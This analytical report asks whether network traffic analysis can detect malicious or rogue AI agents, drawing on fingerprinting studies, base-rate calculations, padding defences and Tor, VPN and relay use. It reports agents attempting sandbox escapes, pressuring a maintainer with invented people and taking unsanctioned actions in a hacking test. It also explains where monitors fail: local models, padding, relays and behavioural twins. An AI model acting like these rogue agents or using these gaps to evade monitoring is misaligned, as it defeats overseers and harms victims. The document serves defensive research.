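Pouryousef and colleagues worked with models they ran themselves. In the first part of the study, they sent each of 60 prompts 100 times to each of 10 small downloadable models, for a total of 60,000 interactions. In the second, they recorded teams of two to five agents working together on 10 kinds of task, such as coding, bargaining and contract analysis. They measured success mostly by balanced accuracy, the average of the recall for each label, so that a common label could not dominate the score.

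The abstract and the detailed results give different figures. For instance, the abstract gives 2,838 team runs, while the method description gives 3,970. The detailed figures are safer to use because it is clear how the researchers obtained them.

| What the classifier had to name | Abstract | Detailed results | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model behind a chat, out of 10 | 97.7% | 95.7% | 10% |
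| The category of the prompt, out of 6 | 76.7% | 67.4% | 16.7% |
| The task of an agent team, out of 10 | Up to 90.7% | 85.3% to 86.0% | 10% |

Models are easy to tell apart because each server packs and paces its text in its own way. A classifier using only burst features identified the model with 94.2% accuracy, compared with 30.2% for one using the total volume and direction of traffic. Even two models built on the same Qwen base were almost never confused. Pouryousef and colleagues conclude that the traffic fingerprint reflects the whole serving system, including the training that a company adds later. A classifier trained to identify a model on one company's servers therefore might not recognise the same model on another's.

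The prompt categories are closer to what a search for misuse would need, since one of the six consisted of adversarial requests. The classifiers identified about 71% of these from the reply traffic, and about 66% of the prompts they labelled adversarial were in fact adversarial. Both figures are well above chance, but each category had only 10 different prompts, and a sixth of all the prompts were adversarial. Code generation and mathematics were the hardest to separate. The classifiers mistook each for the other about 15% of the time, probably because both produce long, step-by-step answers.

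An observer who saw only one agent's traffic could often infer the whole team's task. From that traffic, a classifier identified the task with 66.5% accuracy when all agents communicated with one another, and with 78% accuracy when a central planner directed the work. But the traffic patterns depended heavily on how the team was organised. A classifier trained on one arrangement scored 83% on that arrangement and 52% on the other, though the tasks and the underlying model were the same, so it had partly learned the team's organisation.

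### Harmful agents among harmless ones

Li and colleagues' *ANT* comes closest to the practical question because it includes agents that were told to do harm. It has 3,114 episodes, each a single run of one agent on one task. Five combinations of agent program and model worked through 17 ordinary tasks and three harmful ones. In the 416 harmful episodes, the agents wrote attack code on request, tried to break out of a restricted Python environment, or attacked the practice shop described earlier.

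Li and colleagues used these recordings to test 13 existing traffic analysis methods. Five classify single flows and then combine the results for the episode. The other eight come from website fingerprinting and analyse the whole episode. All 13 had to work without IP addresses, so none could succeed by learning the practice shop's address.

In the first test, the methods classified episodes as malicious or harmless, and all 13 were more than 90% accurate. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the test set had 189 harmless episodes and only 20 malicious ones. A program that labelled every episode harmless would detect no malicious ones and still be right 189 times out of 209, or 90.4% of the time.

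The table converts some of the published rates back into episode counts. Dividing the third column by 189 gives the false positive rate, the share of harmless cases that a method wrongly flags.

| Method | Malicious episodes caught, of 20 | Harmless episodes flagged, of 189 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | 0 | 0 | 90.4% |
| AWF | 3 | 3 | 90.4% |
| FlowLens | 4 | 0 | 92.3% |
| YaTC | 5 | 0 | 92.8% |
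| NetMamba | 5 | 0 | 92.8% |
| TFusion | 6 | 0 | 93.3% |
| TrafficFormer | 6 | 0 | 93.3% |
| Deep Fingerprinting | 17 | 2 | 97.6% |

AWF, an early neural network for website fingerprinting, was no more accurate than a program that flags nothing, because it caught three malicious episodes but also raised three false alarms. Seven of the 13 methods caught fewer than half of the malicious episodes. Tik-Tok, which uses packet timing as well as direction, had the highest accuracy at 98.1%, or four mistakes in 209 episodes.

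Recall also differed sharply between the three harmful tasks. YaTC, NetMamba, TFusion and TrafficFormer caught nearly all of the attacks on the practice shop, but none of the episodes in which an agent wrote malicious code or tried to escape from the Python environment. Since these four methods caught five or six episodes each, the test set probably contained about six attacks on the shop and 14 episodes of the other two kinds. Their low overall recall therefore depends as much on the mix of cases as on the methods. With 14 attacks on the shop and six other episodes, the same methods would have scored around 70%.

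Tik-Tok, NetCLR, ARES and BAPM, all designed for website fingerprinting, performed relatively well on all three harmful tasks. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that misuse leaves an identifiable signature in traffic. The result shows that harmful content can leave a mark on metadata, but there are reasons to be careful about what the signature represents.

One reason is that Li and colleagues split the episodes at random within each task, so the malicious episodes in the test came from the same three tasks as those in the training data. The 3,114 episodes covered only 659 distinct assignments, an average of nearly five episodes each, so an assignment in the test could easily have appeared in training too, carried out by a different agent. The classifier might have learned to recognise those three tasks, which is much easier than recognising a kind of misuse that was not in its training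 data.

The other reason is the small number of cases. With only 20 episodes to detect, each one changes recall by five percentage points. If a method catches 17 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its recall runs from about 62% to 97%. The 189 harmless episodes are also too few to show how often a method would raise false alarms on a busy network.

### Naming the work and its steps

The second test measured whether an observer could tell what kind of work an agent was doing, rather than whether it was doing harm. The 13 methods had to assign each episode to one of five scenarios: software and data work, general questions, assessment of scientific evidence, operation of applications, and cybersecurity misuse. Accuracy ranged from 43.1% to 72.7%. Always answering "general questions" would have been right 34% of the time, so the traffic carries information about the agent's work, but not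 enough to classify a single episode with confidence.

Most of the confusion was between two harmless scenarios. Across all the methods, 35% of the scientific episodes were mistaken for general questions. This makes sense, because in both cases an agent searches, reads and writes an answer, and only the subject differs. The ranking of the methods also changed between the tests. NetMamba was the best at identifying the scenario, but it had detected only five of the 20 malicious episodes.

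Li and colleagues then retrained the eight website methods on parts of the traffic. Compared with the full traffic, average accuracy rose by 5.6 percentage points with only the calls to the model and fell by 4.3 points without them. An observer can therefore infer a lot about the general kind of work from the connection to the model provider, without being able to read any of it. On the remaining traffic, the methods still reached accuracies between 39% and 63%. An agent with a local model would produce only this remaining kind of traffic, although the agents in this experiment all used remote models.

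The third test was to identify the individual steps of an episode, such as searching, fetching a page or writing a script. Li and colleagues used the agents' logs to cut the traffic into segments and had a language model label them, which gave 47 groups of steps. The eight website methods identified the right group for 35.5% to 46.2% of the test segments. Always answering "search" would have been right for 25%.

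The methods identified common steps well and rare ones poorly, so the average overstates how well they handled rare steps. The ten most frequent groups made up 72% of the segments and more than 91% of the correct answers. Many of the steps that would interest an investigator were rare. Of about 2,100 test segments, 50 were attempts to manipulate a database, eight were probes of a sandbox and two were attempts to get around a restriction. These samples are too small to support much of a conclusion about how well traffic analysis recognises an attack in progress. The observer in this test also knew from the logs where each step began, which a real observer would not.

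### Why some attacks show and others do not

The harmful tasks split this way because metadata records how machines interact. An attack on a web application consists of a long series of requests to one server, and few ordinary tasks look similar.

Malicious code differs from harmless code in what it does, but the two can produce similar encrypted traffic. A program that encrypts a folder for ransom can be about as long as one that encrypts it to make a backup, and an agent may need as many model calls to write it. A classifier can separate two tasks only if they tend to produce different traces. If the traces are the same, more training data or a larger neural network will not help, because the observer never received the information that distinguishes the tasks. Escape attempts are also hard to infer because much of the action takes place inside one machine, and only the agent's reports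 to its model cross the network.

Li and colleagues suggest what the more successful methods may have picked up. An agent that tries to get around a restriction fails, consults the model, changes its approach and tries again, so its sequence of calls can differ from that of a routine coding job. But this is a clue about how hard the task was, because an agent struggling with a stubborn bug behaves in much the same way. Finding out how often the two produce similar traffic would require testing the methods on difficult but harmless programming tasks.

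The recorded incidents fit this pattern fairly well: metadata could show the port sweep and the scan of 9,000 targets, but not the false identities on GitHub or the improper form submission. The amount of traffic is also a poor guide to the damage, since one short message with a stolen password can do more harm than thousands of failed requests. (Attack code that escapes notice while an agent is writing it may still become visible later, when somebody runs it against a target, perhaps from another machine.)

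Even an observer who could identify an agent's activity perfectly would not know whether anyone had authorised it. Companies pay people to attack their own systems, and students practise attacks on the same shop that Li and colleagues used. *ANT* labels an episode as malicious based on the task that the researchers assigned, so all of its malicious episodes are cases of misuse. None of the datasets from Li and colleagues, Pouryousef and colleagues or Zhang and colleagues has a label for rogue behaviour, so they can't be used to estimate how often an observer would notice it.

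Canale and Soulis reviewed several of these studies before building a detector that runs on the employee's own machine. They note that an observer who relies on network traffic must be on the network path to record it and needs a separately trained classifier for each agent and provider. The result is a probability, which doesn't identify the program that produced the traffic or the person who was using it.

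## Would traffic analysis find malicious agents on a live network?

Deep Fingerprinting was one of the better methods in the *ANT* experiments. It detected 17 of the 20 malicious episodes, a recall of 85%, and wrongly flagged 2 of the 189 harmless ones, a false positive rate of about 1.1%. Its usefulness on a live network would depend mostly on the proportion of agents doing harm, which the experiments could not measure.

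### False alarms when harmful agents are rare

Suppose a monitor watches a million episodes, and one in 10,000 is malicious. The classifier catches about 85 of the 100 malicious episodes. It also flags about 1.1% of the 999,900 harmless ones, which makes about 10,600 false alarms. About 85 of the roughly 10,700 alarms are correct, a precision of 0.8%. If an analyst needed ten minutes to check each alarm, finding those 85 cases would take nearly 1,800 hours, about a year's work for one person.

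For a recall $r$, a false positive rate $f$ and a malicious share $\pi$, the general formula is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

The table applies Deep Fingerprinting's two rates to a million episodes.

| Malicious share | Malicious episodes caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 85,000 | 9,500 | 90% |
| 1 in 100 | 8,500 | 10,500 | 45% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 850 | 10,600 | 7% |
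| 1 in 10,000 | 85 | 10,600 | 0.8% |

Nobody knows what share of agents are malicious, and it must vary enormously from place to place. The UK AI Security Institute found unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs of its hacking test, or 8%. At that rate, almost nine in ten of the classifier's alarms would be correct. Anthropic's search of about 481 million transcripts found four serious incidents, or roughly one in 100 million. At that rate, the classifier would raise more than a million false alarms for every real case. Both counts concern rogue agents, and misused agents could be much more common.

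The false positive rate is also uncertain because it is based on only two errors. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 3.8%, so a million episodes could produce between 1,300 and 38,000 false alarms. Five other methods raised no false alarms in the same test, but zero in 189 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.6%, or nearly 16,000 false alarms per million.

If one episode in 10,000 were malicious, Deep Fingerprinting would need a false positive rate of about one in 12,000 for half of its alarms to be real. Demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence would take about 35,000 harmless episodes without a false alarm, and *ANT* has 2,698 harmless episodes. Li and colleagues spent $2,176.50 on 3,114 episodes, or about 70 cents each, so 35,000 would cost around $25,000. Making those episodes resemble what a real network carries would be harder than paying for them.

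McDonald and Bar Or made a similar projection for their topic classifier, assuming 10,000 unrelated conversations for every one about money laundering. For 17 of the 28 models, they projected that an observer could find 5% to 20% of the target conversations with 100% precision. Their percentages imply a test set of only about 2,340 unrelated questions, so "100%" means no false alarms among those. For OpenAI's o1-mini, the projected precision falls from 100% at 20% recall to 10.5% at 50% recall, a drop that a single false alarm would produce. A true rate of about 13 false alarms per 10,000 unrelated conversations could also yield none in 2,340, and precision at 20% recall would then be about 1.5%. McDonald and Bar Or say that these extrapolations should be read conservatively.

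A monitor could wait for a second alarm before acting. McDonald and Bar Or expect that several suspicious conversations from the same user would raise an observer's confidence. Suppose the monitor observed each of the million cases twice, and Deep Fingerprinting's errors were independent. If it acted only on two flags, it would catch about 72 of the 100 malicious cases and raise about 110 false alarms instead of 10,600. Precision would rise to 39%. But the errors are probably not independent. Someone whose unusual but legitimate work triggers a false alarm today will probably do the same work tomorrow, so professional security testers could be flagged repeatedly.

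### Traffic that the classifier has not seen

These calculations assume that the laboratory rates would hold on a live network. Pouryousef and colleagues state that they work in a closed world, with no unfamiliar traffic. A live network also carries video calls, backups, software updates and agents that nobody has recorded, and a closed-world classifier would assign each of these to one of its known categories.

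*ANT*'s risk test uses two labels, malicious and harmless, but its malicious examples come from just three tasks. In the UK institute's test, an agent invented people to put pressure on a software maintainer. Traffic from an agent doing this resembles none of *ANT*'s malicious examples, so nobody can predict from these results how a classifier would label it.

The classifier in these experiments also did not have to separate one activity from another. Pouryousef and colleagues assume the observer knows when each interaction begins and ends, and they split their own captures using recorded start and end times. Li and colleagues ran each task in its own isolated network space, so no other program's packets could mix with it. On an office laptop, a browser, a mail program and two agents may all be active at once.

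The experiments were harder than real monitoring in one respect, because both groups withheld IP addresses from their classifiers. A real monitor normally has those addresses, can often get the destination's name, and may have a record of what is normal for a particular machine. A detector that combined this information with traffic patterns might do better than these results suggest.

Even modest changes can reduce a classifier's accuracy, though. When Pouryousef and colleagues reworded the prompts, accuracy at identifying the model fell from 93.2% to 69.5%. They also note earlier findings that website fingerprinting may not work as well on real traffic as in the laboratory. Li and colleagues similarly warn that they collected part of their data in controlled local environments, where the timing may differ from real use.

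A classifier that worked at first would also become outdated. Li and colleagues recorded fixed versions of three agent programs: Claude Code 2.1.212, Codex CLI 0.135.0 and Qwen Code 0.17.1. An update might make a program fetch pages differently, or run searches itself instead of leaving them to the provider. A new model might finish the same task in half as many steps. The Codex recordings used GPT-5.4, but by July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents with GPT-5.6 Sol. The classifier could be retrained, but someone would have to keep collecting new examples of both harmless and malicious work.

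Lists of known services also go out of date. Canale and Soulis maintain a catalogue with 184 entries for services that agents contact and 39 signatures of AI tools. While writing their paper, they found that an earlier version of the catalogue lacked an address range that Anthropic documents for its service. They write that such lists change monthly and need the same upkeep as antivirus signatures.

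An agent that runs its model locally leaves much less traffic to analyse, because its exchanges with the model never leave the machine. An attack on another machine would still cross the network, so an observer might see the attack but none of the planning before it.

### Programs that behave alike

In a November 2026 study of unapproved agents on Windows machines, Canale and Soulis argue that behaviour alone cannot separate an agent from ordinary software. They describe a running program $p$ as a pair,

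$$x(p) = (\beta(p), \iota(p))$$

Here $\beta$ is what the program does, such as the processes it starts and the number, timing and volume of its connections, and $\iota$ covers the names of the software and the remote services it contacts. Two programs are behavioural twins if they have the same $\beta$ but a different $\iota$.

A detector that uses only $\beta$ must give the same answer for both twins. If one is an agent and the other isn't, the detector either misses the agent or flags the other program by mistake. Canale and Soulis call this trivial, but they show how easily twins arise. A small script might keep a connection to a language model open and run a command every few seconds. If its author replaces the model with an online index of software packages, the result is an ordinary automation script that behaves identically.

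The test ran 12 synthetic agents and nine harmless workloads five times each on one Windows 11 laptop. Three of the harmless workloads used the same scripts as the agents but contacted two package indexes and a Microsoft business service instead of a model.

Two simple behavioural rules flagged any program that had a connection on the usual port for encrypted web traffic and had also started a command shell. One rule covered only interpreters and similar programs, such as Python, and the other covered every program. The narrower rule caught nine of the 12 agents and the broader rule caught ten, but both also flagged all three twins and a routine package installation. Outside the planned tests, the broader rule also flagged the laptop's code editor and the Windows desktop program.

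Agent Detector, the tool that Canale and Soulis built, also uses the identity of the remote service. It looks for a command shell only after other evidence, usually the service's name or address, indicates that the program is talking to a language model. It flagged none of the nine harmless workloads and detected all 12 agents in most runs, although it caught two of them in only three of five runs.

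Agent Detector could sometimes identify the remote service only briefly. When a provider shares a delivery network with unrelated sites, its IP address does not identify it. Agent Detector then relies on the laptop's DNS cache, a temporary record of the names the machine has recently looked up. Canale and Soulis ran agents that each kept one connection open for six minutes. They could identify the provider for two to five minutes when the agents connected to Mistral, OpenRouter or Groq. For OpenAI the limit was about one minute, and in one of three attempts they could not identify it at all. An hourly scan would usually miss such an agent. Connections to Anthropic did not have this problem, because Anthropic uses its own range of addresses.

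A network monitor could remove the time limit by keeping a permanent record of DNS answers, but only if DNS queries were readable. If agents used both encrypted DNS and Encrypted Client Hello, the monitor would have to rely more on traffic patterns, which are much weaker evidence when twins are common.

The test was too small to give reliable error rates. The tool raised no false alarms on nine harmless workloads, which is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 28%. Canale and Soulis also changed two of the tool's rules after seeing its results on some of the same cases, and they scanned each agent within seconds of its start, when DNS evidence is freshest. They say the test shows what each kind of evidence can detect and does not rank detectors. In separate trials, the tool missed an agent that used an unlisted relay, one that ran for only five seconds, and one inside a virtual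 machine.

Canale and Soulis acknowledge a limit to the twin argument. Their two rules did not account for some differences between real agents and ordinary automation, such as the rhythm of a streamed reply or the delay between a reply and the next command. Traffic analysis uses this kind of information, so a better behavioural detector might separate many real agents from other software.

But even a perfect agent detector would not show whether an attack was authorized. A hired security tester and a criminal could use the same agent, model and provider, in which case $\beta$ and $\iota$ might both fail to distinguish the test from the crime.

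### Padding that protects users also hinders monitors

Some model providers have started making traffic analysis harder in order to protect their users. McDonald and Bar Or began warning providers in June 2025 about the topic classifier they had built. OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes that August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some other providers declined to make changes, and several did not respond.

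OpenAI adds random text of varying length to each piece of a streamed reply, so packet sizes no longer closely match word length. According to iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics*, Microsoft and Mistral took the same approach. The padding hinders a security team looking for misuse as much as it hinders a government looking for dissidents.

McDonald and Bar Or measured how much three kinds of protection reduced the classifier's score. They used GPT-4o mini for this because it was very vulnerable and unusually hard to protect.

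| Protection | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Sending tokens in groups of five | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Inserting dummy packets | 98.1% | 93.3% |

The padding figures compare real traffic with and without the protection, while the other two come from simulations. Results for other models varied widely. With dummy packets, the score of a classifier that used only packet sizes fell from 90.0% to 72.1% for xAI's Grok 3 mini but hardly changed for Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. Dummy packets also typically doubled or tripled traffic.

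A fall of four or five points can matter a great deal when the target is rare. Four models scored between 90% and 94% in the main experiment without any of these protections. At one target conversation in 10,000, the projected precision for all four was 2.3% or less at a recall of 10%. These projections are rough because they depend on only a few false alarms, but they fit the judgement of McDonald and Bar Or, who both work at Microsoft, that padding probably removes the practical risk from current methods, and Microsoft takes the same view of its own fix.

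Padding and grouping probably hinder some ways of monitoring agents more than others. Zhang and colleagues report that these defenses largely defeat current attempts to reconstruct a conversation. But their AgentPrint system also uses the pauses and large bursts that occur when an agent calls a tool. Padding each piece of text by a small amount should change these much less. Padding the provider's replies also doesn't hide a port sweep or repeated requests to a victim's server.

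Padding therefore probably hinders a monitor most when the harmful part is in the conversation, as when an agent writes attack code. Most methods in *ANT* already had difficulty with such cases. But McDonald and Bar Or measured topic recognition, so their figures don't show how many malicious agents a monitor would miss because of padding.

### One company's network and a whole country's

A company that monitors its own network can avoid some false alarms because it knows what its machines are for. Without a classifier, it can notice an outside connection from a test server that should be offline, or traffic from a training server that looks like cryptocurrency mining, as happened at Alibaba. It can also raise the share of alarms that are likely to be real by concentrating on a few risky machines.

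A company can also check alarms fairly easily. If it had 1,000 agent episodes a day, Deep Fingerprinting's false positive rate would produce about 11 false alarms. Staff could open the machine's logs or ask the employee what the agent was doing. They would have to do this every day, though, and some harmful agents would not trigger an alarm.

Owners may not be watching, though. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) warns that AI developers may lack the monitoring to notice when their own models do harm. The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic support that warning.

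A state would face more false alarms and find them harder to check. If a national network carried 100 million agent episodes a day, the same false positive rate would produce more than a million false alarms daily. The state would not own most of the machines involved, and encryption would prevent it from reading a flagged conversation to see whether the alarm was real. It would have to ask the provider, the network's owner or the user for information, so encryption would slow both detection and checking.

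*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise whose participants reached a similar conclusion. In four runs, they played senior US security officials facing a massive cyberattack, and learned only after about a week of game time that the attackers were uncontrolled AI agents. Participants noted that the government would have limited ability to monitor the agents and would need information from those who own or operate the affected networks. This is a judgement made in a fictional crisis rather than a measurement, but it agrees with how investigators worked out what had happened at Hugging Face.

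A state would also have to decide what its monitors should look for. In another RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) examined emergencies in which people can no longer adequately restrain an AI system. They found no consensus on which capabilities could lead to such an emergency or on the best warning signs. This lack of consensus is a serious obstacle for traffic analysis, because a classifier needs labelled examples of what it should detect.

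According to Somani and colleagues, detection relies on developers' own testing before release and monitoring afterwards, with limited checks by independent evaluators. These methods work poorly for models that anyone can download and modify, because people can use them without the developer seeing. A government might therefore most want network evidence about agents that run such models, but an agent that runs its model locally produces less network traffic to analyse.

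Even a correct alarm might not lead to action. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* has since proposed warning indicators and a severity scale. At level 5, the system has fundamentally compromised the means of control, and corrective measures no longer work. The scale could help officials decide how seriously to treat an incident, but someone would still have to confirm the incident first.

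Defenders would also need to know who was behind an attack. In the exercise that Smith and colleagues describe, participants favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue agent. A traffic classifier might correctly identify an attack on a web application, but the packets could look the same whichever of the three was responsible.

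## What do Tor, VPNs and relays change?

A request's source address is often an investigator's first lead. Virtual private networks (VPNs), Tor and residential proxies all put another machine between an agent and its destination, so the destination sees that machine's address instead. They also make it harder for the agent's network and carrier to see where the traffic is going. They do not affect what monitoring software on the agent's machine can record, and the model provider can still read every prompt and reply.

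### What each tool hides, and from whom

A VPN sends a machine's traffic through an encrypted tunnel to a server run by the VPN company, which forwards it to its destination. The carrier sees one long connection to that server. The DNS lookups and server names that revealed each site in the Claude Code example normally travel inside the tunnel. But the VPN company now knows the customer's address and can see which servers the customer contacts, as the carrier could before.

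Tor divides this knowledge among three relays, which form a path called a circuit. Volunteers run most relays. Only the entry relay, or guard, has the user's address, and only the exit relay has the destination. Traffic travels in cells of equal size, with a layer of encryption for each relay. *A Measurement of Genuine Tor Traces for Realistic Website Fingerprinting* (Jansen, Wails and Johnson, 2024) explains that a classifier for Tor traffic therefore usually gets only the time and direction of each cell, whereas VPN traffic can also reveal packet sizes.

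Tor does not normally hide the fact that someone is using it. Most relays appear in a public list, so a local network can compare its outgoing connections with that list. (Tor also has unlisted entry points, called bridges, for people whose governments block the listed ones.)

A residential proxy sends traffic through somebody's home internet connection. The household may have agreed to this in return for money or a free app, or it may not know, because malware has taken over one of its devices. The visitor looks like an ordinary home customer to the destination.

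| Tool | What the agent's carrier still sees | Who can link the agent to its destination | What the destination sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPN | A connection to the VPN server, with its timing and packet sizes | The VPN company | The VPN server's address, which many customers may share |
| Tor | A connection to an entry relay, usually a listed one, with its timing and volume | No single relay | The address of an exit relay, which is publicly listed |
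| Residential proxy | A connection to the proxy service, with its timing and packet sizes | The proxy company | The IP address of a household |

### Fingerprinting over Tor outside the laboratory

An observer near the user can try to identify the hidden destination by fingerprinting the traffic. Researchers have studied this for longer on Tor than on AI agents, and Pouryousef and colleagues note that research on language-model traffic has lacked shared datasets like those Tor researchers use. The studies below all concern visits to websites, so they apply to agents only by analogy.

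Earlier researchers mostly trained and tested their classifiers on visits made by automated browsers. Cherubin, Jansen and Troncoso (2022), in *Online Website Fingerprinting*, were the first to use genuine Tor traffic. They ran an exit relay, where site domains are visible, and trained a classifier on real visits, scrambling the site names to protect users. In one week of July 2020 they observed 3.9 million traces from 671,149 websites. The classifier was more than 95% accurate when looking for five popular sites, but less than 80% accurate for 25 sites and about 60% for 100.

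In a separate test on real traffic, Cherubin and colleagues found that classifiers trained on automated visits did much worse than those trained on real visits. On the most favourable of ten sets of five sites, average precision, which summarises precision across all levels of recall, was 0.03 after training on automated visits and 0.52 after training on real ones.

The GTT23 dataset, which Jansen, Wails and Johnson collected, helps explain the gap. It contains 13.9 million circuits that real users opened to 1.14 million domains over 13 weeks in 2023. The median circuit carried 25 cells, or at most about 10 kilobytes of content, while more than 90% of web pages are larger than 450 kilobytes. Most circuits therefore probably never carried a complete page. About 80% of the domains appeared only once, which gives a classifier very little to learn from.

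*CELLSHIFT* (Jansen, 2026) used this dataset for a more realistic test. The test had a separate classifier for each of 200 popular websites, and the sites appeared as often as Tor users visited them. The traces came from exit relays, so Jansen adjusted their timing to resemble what an observer at the entry would see. The training method with the best recall detected 66% of the visits to a typical site, but only 21% of its alarms were correct (both figures are medians). Tuning the classifiers for precision raised median precision to 49%, but allowed recall to fall as low as 20%.

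Shadbeh, Khajavi and Wang reported much better results for the observer in *Reality Check for Tor Website Fingerprinting in the Open World* (March 2026). They ran an entry relay and recorded real users' traffic, without addresses or destinations, as background. Their own automated clients then visited 103 chosen web pages. Deep Fingerprinting, trained on visits from Australia and tested on visits from Canada, had a recall of 92.2% and a precision of 95.6%. An entry relay can separate a user's circuits, but a carrier cannot. When they simulated the carrier's view, recall fell only slightly, to 90.5%, and precision to 93.6%.

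These results conflict less than they appear to, because the studies tested different tasks. Jansen's classifiers had to recognise real people's visits to any page of a site, at the frequencies at which those visits naturally occur. Shadbeh and colleagues looked for repeated automated visits to a list of particular pages, and they calculated precision by assuming that one visit in 11 is to a listed page. Their published scores imply a false positive rate of about 0.34%. At that rate, if only one visit in 1,000 were to a listed page, precision would fall to about 21%, although a stricter threshold could raise it while lowering recall.

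Fingerprinting over Tor therefore looks practical for checking whether a particular suspect opens one of a few known pages, but much less practical for searching everyone's traffic. An agent that loads the same page the same way every time might be easier to recognise than a person, but these tests did not include agents.

Shadbeh and colleagues also found that the recall of one such classifier, Deep Fingerprinting, fell from 95% to 58% over six months as web pages changed. Tor has also added Conflux, a feature meant to reduce congestion, which can split one connection between two circuits that normally have different entry relays. An observer at one of these relays then sees only part of the page load, and in the team's tests recall fell to 28.7%. A carrier still sees both parts, so Conflux does little to protect a user from it.

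### A botnet noticed by its size

Volume alone can expose automated traffic, even when nobody can tell where it is going. In August 2013, the estimated number of daily Tor users began to climb, rising from roughly one million to more than five million within about a month. No political event seemed to explain the increase, and Tor's developers soon concluded that a botnet had caused it. Security researchers linked it to malware known as Mevade or Sefnit, whose operators had moved its communications to Tor. The new clients seemed to send little traffic to outside websites, but millions of them were setting up circuits, which strained the relays.

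The jump in numbers showed that something automated had arrived, but not who was running it. The jump was obvious only because millions of machines joined at about the same time. Jansen and colleagues put Tor's daily users at more than three million. A thousand agents would add about 0.03% to that number, too little to notice in the daily count.

Relay operators can see more detail. At their entry relay, Shadbeh and colleagues found a few connections that had each opened more than 10,000 circuits, most of them carrying almost no data. These connections accounted for about three quarters of the background traffic in the later of two recording periods, and the researchers discarded their traffic as abuse. GTT23 shows something similar from the exit side. About 96% of its circuits first connected to web ports, and most of the rest went to services that look up who owns an internet address. Jansen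 and colleagues cite earlier work that traced such lookups to automated scans of large networks.

Heavy automated use of Tor can therefore stand out, but volume does not distinguish an AI agent from a simple script.

### Noticing an attack and tracing it

The target of an attack can notice it without knowing where it came from, as Hugging Face did, because the target can read the requests whichever relay delivered them. Anonymity tools still make detection somewhat harder, because a service may not realise that suspicious requests from ten different addresses are part of the same attack.

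Defenders can still connect attacks by other means when Tor, VPNs or relays hide their source. Dekel and Fakterman tracked intrusions in which attackers deployed autonomous agents, and found that the agents used standard tools but left distinct traces (*Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, November 2026). Acronis' *BOSSAI* (November 2026) describes one operator who used 12 agents against organisations in 11 countries. Evidence that the same operator is behind several attacks can help defenders even before anyone knows the operator's name.

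Anonymity tools hinder finding the name of whoever is behind the traffic more than any other task. A Tor exit relay's address leads to a volunteer who never knew where the traffic came from. The authorities may be able to get a customer's name from a VPN or proxy company, but only if it keeps the right records and they can compel it to hand them over.

Fingerprinting does little to help the victim of an attack, because it infers the destination of a known user's traffic and the victim needs to identify an unknown user. To use it for this, investigators would need traffic recorded near the attacker, whose location they don't yet know. Another method, end-to-end correlation, matches traffic entering Tor with traffic leaving it, but as Cherubin and colleagues note, it requires an observer at both ends.

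Investigators can also attribute activity using evidence other than network addresses, such as reused credentials, an account with a model provider, or the storage account that helped connect the OpenAI and Hugging Face investigations. By November 2026, after both companies had published reports on the incident, *The Great Escape* (Fetterman, 2026) could describe the activity of OpenAI's agents as fully traceable through public records. Hugging Face did not have those records while it was responding to the attack in July.

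A rogue agent may be easier to attribute than a misused one. A developer that discovers its own agent was responsible can search the agent's transcripts and tell the victim, while a criminal who directs an agent has a strong incentive to stay silent.

Uncertainty about the source matters most when a government has to decide how to respond. For that reason, participants in RAND's exercise on a cyberattack by rogue agents wanted rapid attribution. Smith and colleagues report that many of them considered current capabilities inadequate for dealing with such an attack. If rogue agents were the cause, they thought an effective response might be nearly impossible because the agents had already spread so widely.

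The participants prioritized rapid analysis of AI and cyber incidents, more resilient critical infrastructure and a detailed response plan made in advance. Only some of these measures depend on identifying the attacker. For example, a hospital that can keep working without its network is better protected whether the attacker is a state, a criminal or a rogue agent.

### Agents and ordinary services

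The AISI hacking test is the clearest documented case of an agent using an anonymity network, but one test cannot show how often agents do this. The Tor connection that raised the alarm in that test might have gone unnoticed on a network where many people use Tor for legitimate reasons.

Agents in the other incidents used more ordinary routes, such as an SSH tunnel, a storage account and link-shortening services. Any service that passes data from one party to another can act as a relay, including code repositories, file stores and message boards.

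Blocking Tor would not have closed any of these routes. A company could also block the services, but its staff may need them for work. If it allows them, anyone monitoring the local network sees an encrypted connection to a familiar domain name. The service's operator can see the account and often the stored files, unless the agent encrypted them first.

### Who depends on anonymity, and the case for blocking

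Many people use Tor because exposure could put them in danger. *How Unique is Your .onion?* (2017) notes that onion services, sites reachable only through Tor, include whistleblowing platforms and activist blogs. Shadbeh and colleagues point to users in heavily censored regions who rely on Tor for their safety, and name guides for protesters as an example of the sensitive pages people visit.

The evidence establishes that vulnerable people depend on Tor, but it is much harder to say how many do or what share of users they make up. Even the total number of users is uncertain, with Cherubin and colleagues citing estimates from two to eight million a day. Jansen and colleagues scrambled the domain names in GTT23 and destroyed the secret value used to do it, so researchers cannot use the dataset to count visits to news sites, shops or criminal markets.

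Blocking Tor makes most sense on machines that have no need for it. An organisation can forbid it on its test servers without affecting any dissident or journalist. The Tor Project's *A Critique of Website Traffic Fingerprinting Attacks* points out that fingerprinting studies assume an observer who is unable or unwilling to block Tor outright. A company that owns the network is often able and willing to block Tor, and if it does, it doesn't need a classifier to infer what is happening inside the traffic.

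Public websites face a harder choice. They can recognise visitors who come through listed Tor exit relays, but many people share each relay, and a site usually cannot tell which of them are agents unless an agent presents some kind of signed identity. If much of a site's abuse comes through Tor, the operator has good reason to require more from those visitors, but blocking them all also shuts out readers whose governments censor the site.

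Some sites restrict Tor users without blocking them completely. Wikipedia lets people read its articles through Tor but generally blocks them from editing. This fits the risk from agents fairly well, since an agent that can post messages or submit code can usually do more damage than one that can only read. But it stops a person in danger from contributing anonymously.

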